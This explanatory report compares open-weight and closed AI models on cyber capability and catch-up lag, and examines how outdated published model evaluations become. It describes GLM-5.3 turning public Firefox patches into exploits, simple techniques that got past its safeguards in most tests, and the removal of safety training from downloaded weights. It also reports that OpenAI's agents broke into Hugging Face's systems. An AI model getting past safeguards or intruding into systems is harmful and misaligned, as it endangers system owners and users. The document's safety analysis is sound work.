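AISI summarizes its 2026 results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it found for 2025 models. The newer range describes GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two open models. On the simulated networks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model even when it came out. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few networks, and they lack the defenders and alarms of a well-protected company. Two recent models are also weak evidence of a trend.

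Lyptus Research found that the length of the cyber tasks that closed models could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models were 5.7 months behind, so they could complete tasks about half as long.

The meaning of Lee and Barry's figure of 6 to 7 months depends on the date it is counted back from. Mantell and Stewart count back from when they were writing, 23 October, which gives late March to late April. On that reading, GLM-5.3 was only four or five months behind at release, if Z.ai (Zhipu AI) released its weights at the end of August as planned. Fasano and colleagues similarly say that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived about five months after its announcement. If the 6 to 7 months are instead counted back from GLM-5.3's release, GLM-5.3 matched only models that came out before Mythos Preview.

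### Why the cyber lag differs from the general one

The general gap between open and closed models is four to six months, depending on how researchers define catching up. That definition may also explain part of the difference from the cyber figures. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

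Developers can shorten the lag in one field by training for it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained its open model GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks in controlled environments. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, beating Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed those two on ExploitBench, which tests building attacks that exploit real flaws.

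A sudden advance at the frontier has the opposite effect. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capability. If open models had stayed five months behind that trend, they would have needed about a year to match Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 seems to have come close much sooner, perhaps because of its specialized training. AISI's July results don't settle how long open models take to catch up after such a jump, because both open models it tested matched closed models from before Mythos Preview.

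Wide availability also comes in stages. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) notes that most people who can download the model can't run it. The article describes a Mozilla report in which the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model on a general index, and the best that fits on one GPU scored 23 points below. A criminal without a data center may still be able to rent access from a hosting company, but the company can then monitor the account. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models running on consumer GPUs matched frontier performance within a year.

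### What defenders did with the time

Mozilla used early access to Mythos Preview to look for flaws in its Firefox browser. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits the results to more capable models and to better methods for directing them and filtering out false alarms. Security teams therefore have to spend part of the preparation period learning to use the model. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla was optimistic that defenders could now win "decisively".

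Finding and fixing a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the update. Because Firefox's code is public, attackers can study a fix before it reaches users. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, showed that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases. Defenders then have only the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, which can be much shorter than the lag between closed and open models. A browser maker can deliver updates faster, but a hospital with old equipment may not be able to.

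In October 2026, a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures strained security teams. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) thinks the strain may be a sign that the system is working, because more people are now finding and fixing flaws. The number of disclosures can't show whether defenders are winning, because it rises when they find more flaws, even if attackers are exploiting fewer. A better measure would be how many flaws attackers exploit before a fix reaches most users.

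Open models also help defenders who don't qualify for early access to closed ones. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But the article quotes a critic who argues that criminals can change tactics in a week, while a hospital can't.

### Evidence that is old when it appears

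Policymakers and companies deciding how to prepare for AI often rely on published research about what it can do. Research takes time, so a new paper may describe a model that newer ones surpassed long ago.

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured this gap in studies of medicine, law, coding, education, scientific reasoning and other fields. They found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that tested language models. For each paper, they compared the ECI score of the most capable model tested with that of the best public model available when the researchers ran the test. The median gap was 10.45 points, or about eight months of progress at 15 points a year, and it grew by about 4 points a year.

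Most papers don't say when the researchers ran their tests, so for those papers Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. If the tests were actually earlier, this method compares their models with a later, stronger frontier model and overstates the gap. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or less than three months of progress. Those papers may come from unusually careful researchers who also choose newer models, so the median for all papers could be higher.

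The search for papers is another source of error. It matched certain words in titles and missed an estimated 40% of relevant papers in the fields where the researchers checked. The missed papers seemed to test slightly weaker models. Many papers also name the model only as "ChatGPT", which the researchers took to mean GPT-3.5. A different rule that took the paper's date into account lowered the median gap to 9.01 points.

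The gap in ECI points can grow even if research isn't getting slower, because the same delay in months leaves a wider gap when the frontier rises faster. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measured the delay in months instead, using 11,628 records from PubMed, a database of medical papers. For each paper that named a model in its title or abstract, the study counted the time from the release of the newest model named to the paper's publication. The average rose from about 4 months in early 2023 to 18 months in mid-2026.

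Some of that increase was almost inevitable. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a paper about it in early 2023 could not have had a long lag. After that, a discontinued model gets three months older every quarter, even if researchers don't change which models they study. Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated how fast the lag would have grown if researchers had kept using the same mix of model families as in 2023. The answer was 0.753 quarters per quarter, while the actual rate was 0.329, so switching to newer models offset

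1 − 0.329 / 0.753 = 56%

of the ageing.

Only about half the records named a model whose age the researchers could calculate. The researchers also grouped "ChatGPT" with GPT-3.5, which overstates the lag when a paper used a newer model through ChatGPT. They treated a paper about GPT-4 as if it had used the latest version of GPT-4 available at publication, which can understate the lag.

These rules affect the study's finding about randomized trials, the strongest kind of medical evidence. The median trial tested a model that was 21 months old, while the median preprint tested one that was 3 months old. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this gap to the choice of model rather than the length of trials, because 62% of trials used a discontinued model family and the other 22 trials had no extra lag. But a trial that chose GPT-3.5 in 2023, when it was current, and published its results in 2025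 would count as using a discontinued model. The rule about versions would also make a slow trial of GPT-4 appear up to date. The length of trials could therefore still explain much of the gap.

Researchers also use models as tools, for example to classify documents. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked this use of 62 models in more than 108,000 papers that cited them. With each later release year, models took 27% less time to reach their peak use, and their use stayed above half the peak for 23% less time. Models released in 2019 took 4 years on average to peak, while those released in 2023 took 1.5 years.

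The data end in 2025, so they would miss the peak of a 2023 model that peaks in 2027. Trišović left out models whose use was still rising and required at least three years of data, but this doesn't remove the bias toward early peaks. A model from 2023 has exactly three yearly counts, and a quadratic curve like the one she used can always pass through three points, so a good fit isn't evidence that the peak is real. The earlier fall, from 4 years for models released in 2019 to 2.9 for those from 2021, is more convincing because the 2021 models have five years of data. Trišović also reports that the overall pattern held when she required models to be older.

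Scientists can abandon models sooner and still fall further behind the frontier, because it may be advancing faster than they switch. The three studies also cover different activities, namely testing models and using them as tools.

The age of a result matters most when the model failed. A 2026 model may be able to diagnose a disease that a 2024 model couldn't, while newer models can probably still do what older ones could. Safety findings can go out of date whether the older model did well or badly, since a developer may have fixed an old weakness or a more capable model may have a new one.

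### What faster absorption means for safety testing

When a developer takes a year to adopt a published method, outside researchers have that year to study its risks in small models. If the lag falls to three months, so does the time for this research. Faster adoption could therefore leave testers with less experience of each new method, even if companies give them just as many days with the finished model. Outside researchers get no warning if the company keeps the method secret until release, as OpenAI did with the training behind o1.

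Testing before release is especially important for open-weight models. If testers find a problem after release, the developer of a closed model can improve its safeguards, monitor users and withdraw the model. AISI notes that a developer who publishes the weights permanently loses these options. Anyone who downloads the weights can also often undo the training that made the model refuse harmful requests.

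Axios reports that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Fasano and colleagues still got around the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests using simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and ran the comparison itself, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. A longer delay might not have helped much, because people can easily remove safeguards once they have the weights.

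### Do safety methods spread as fast as capability methods?

Nobody seems to have measured this well. Like a study of adoption lags, a proper study would need a list of methods that includes those nobody adopted. It would also need dates, which developers seldom publish.

Safety methods probably spread quickly when they also make a model more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known example. Paul Christiano and colleagues described it in 2017, partly as a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI used it in InstructGPT in 2022, and other companies soon adopted it because customers preferred models that followed instructions. A filter that blocks dangerous requests has less commercial appeal because it costs money to run, sometimes blocks harmless requests, and mostly benefits people who never use the model.

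Some safety methods also can't be used with every kind of model. A company can monitor conversations and ban users only while it controls access, so these safeguards don't work when someone runs an open model on their own computers. Rules may not make up for this. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models did not appear to cover open ones.

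Researchers could start by measuring results instead of trying to date methods. They could choose a set of attacks that one developer's models resist and test every later model from its rivals against them. The time until a rival's model resisted them equally well would be a catch-up lag for safeguards, which researchers could compare with the catch-up lag for capability. They would also need to add new attacks, because a developer could train its models to resist the old ones without making them safer.
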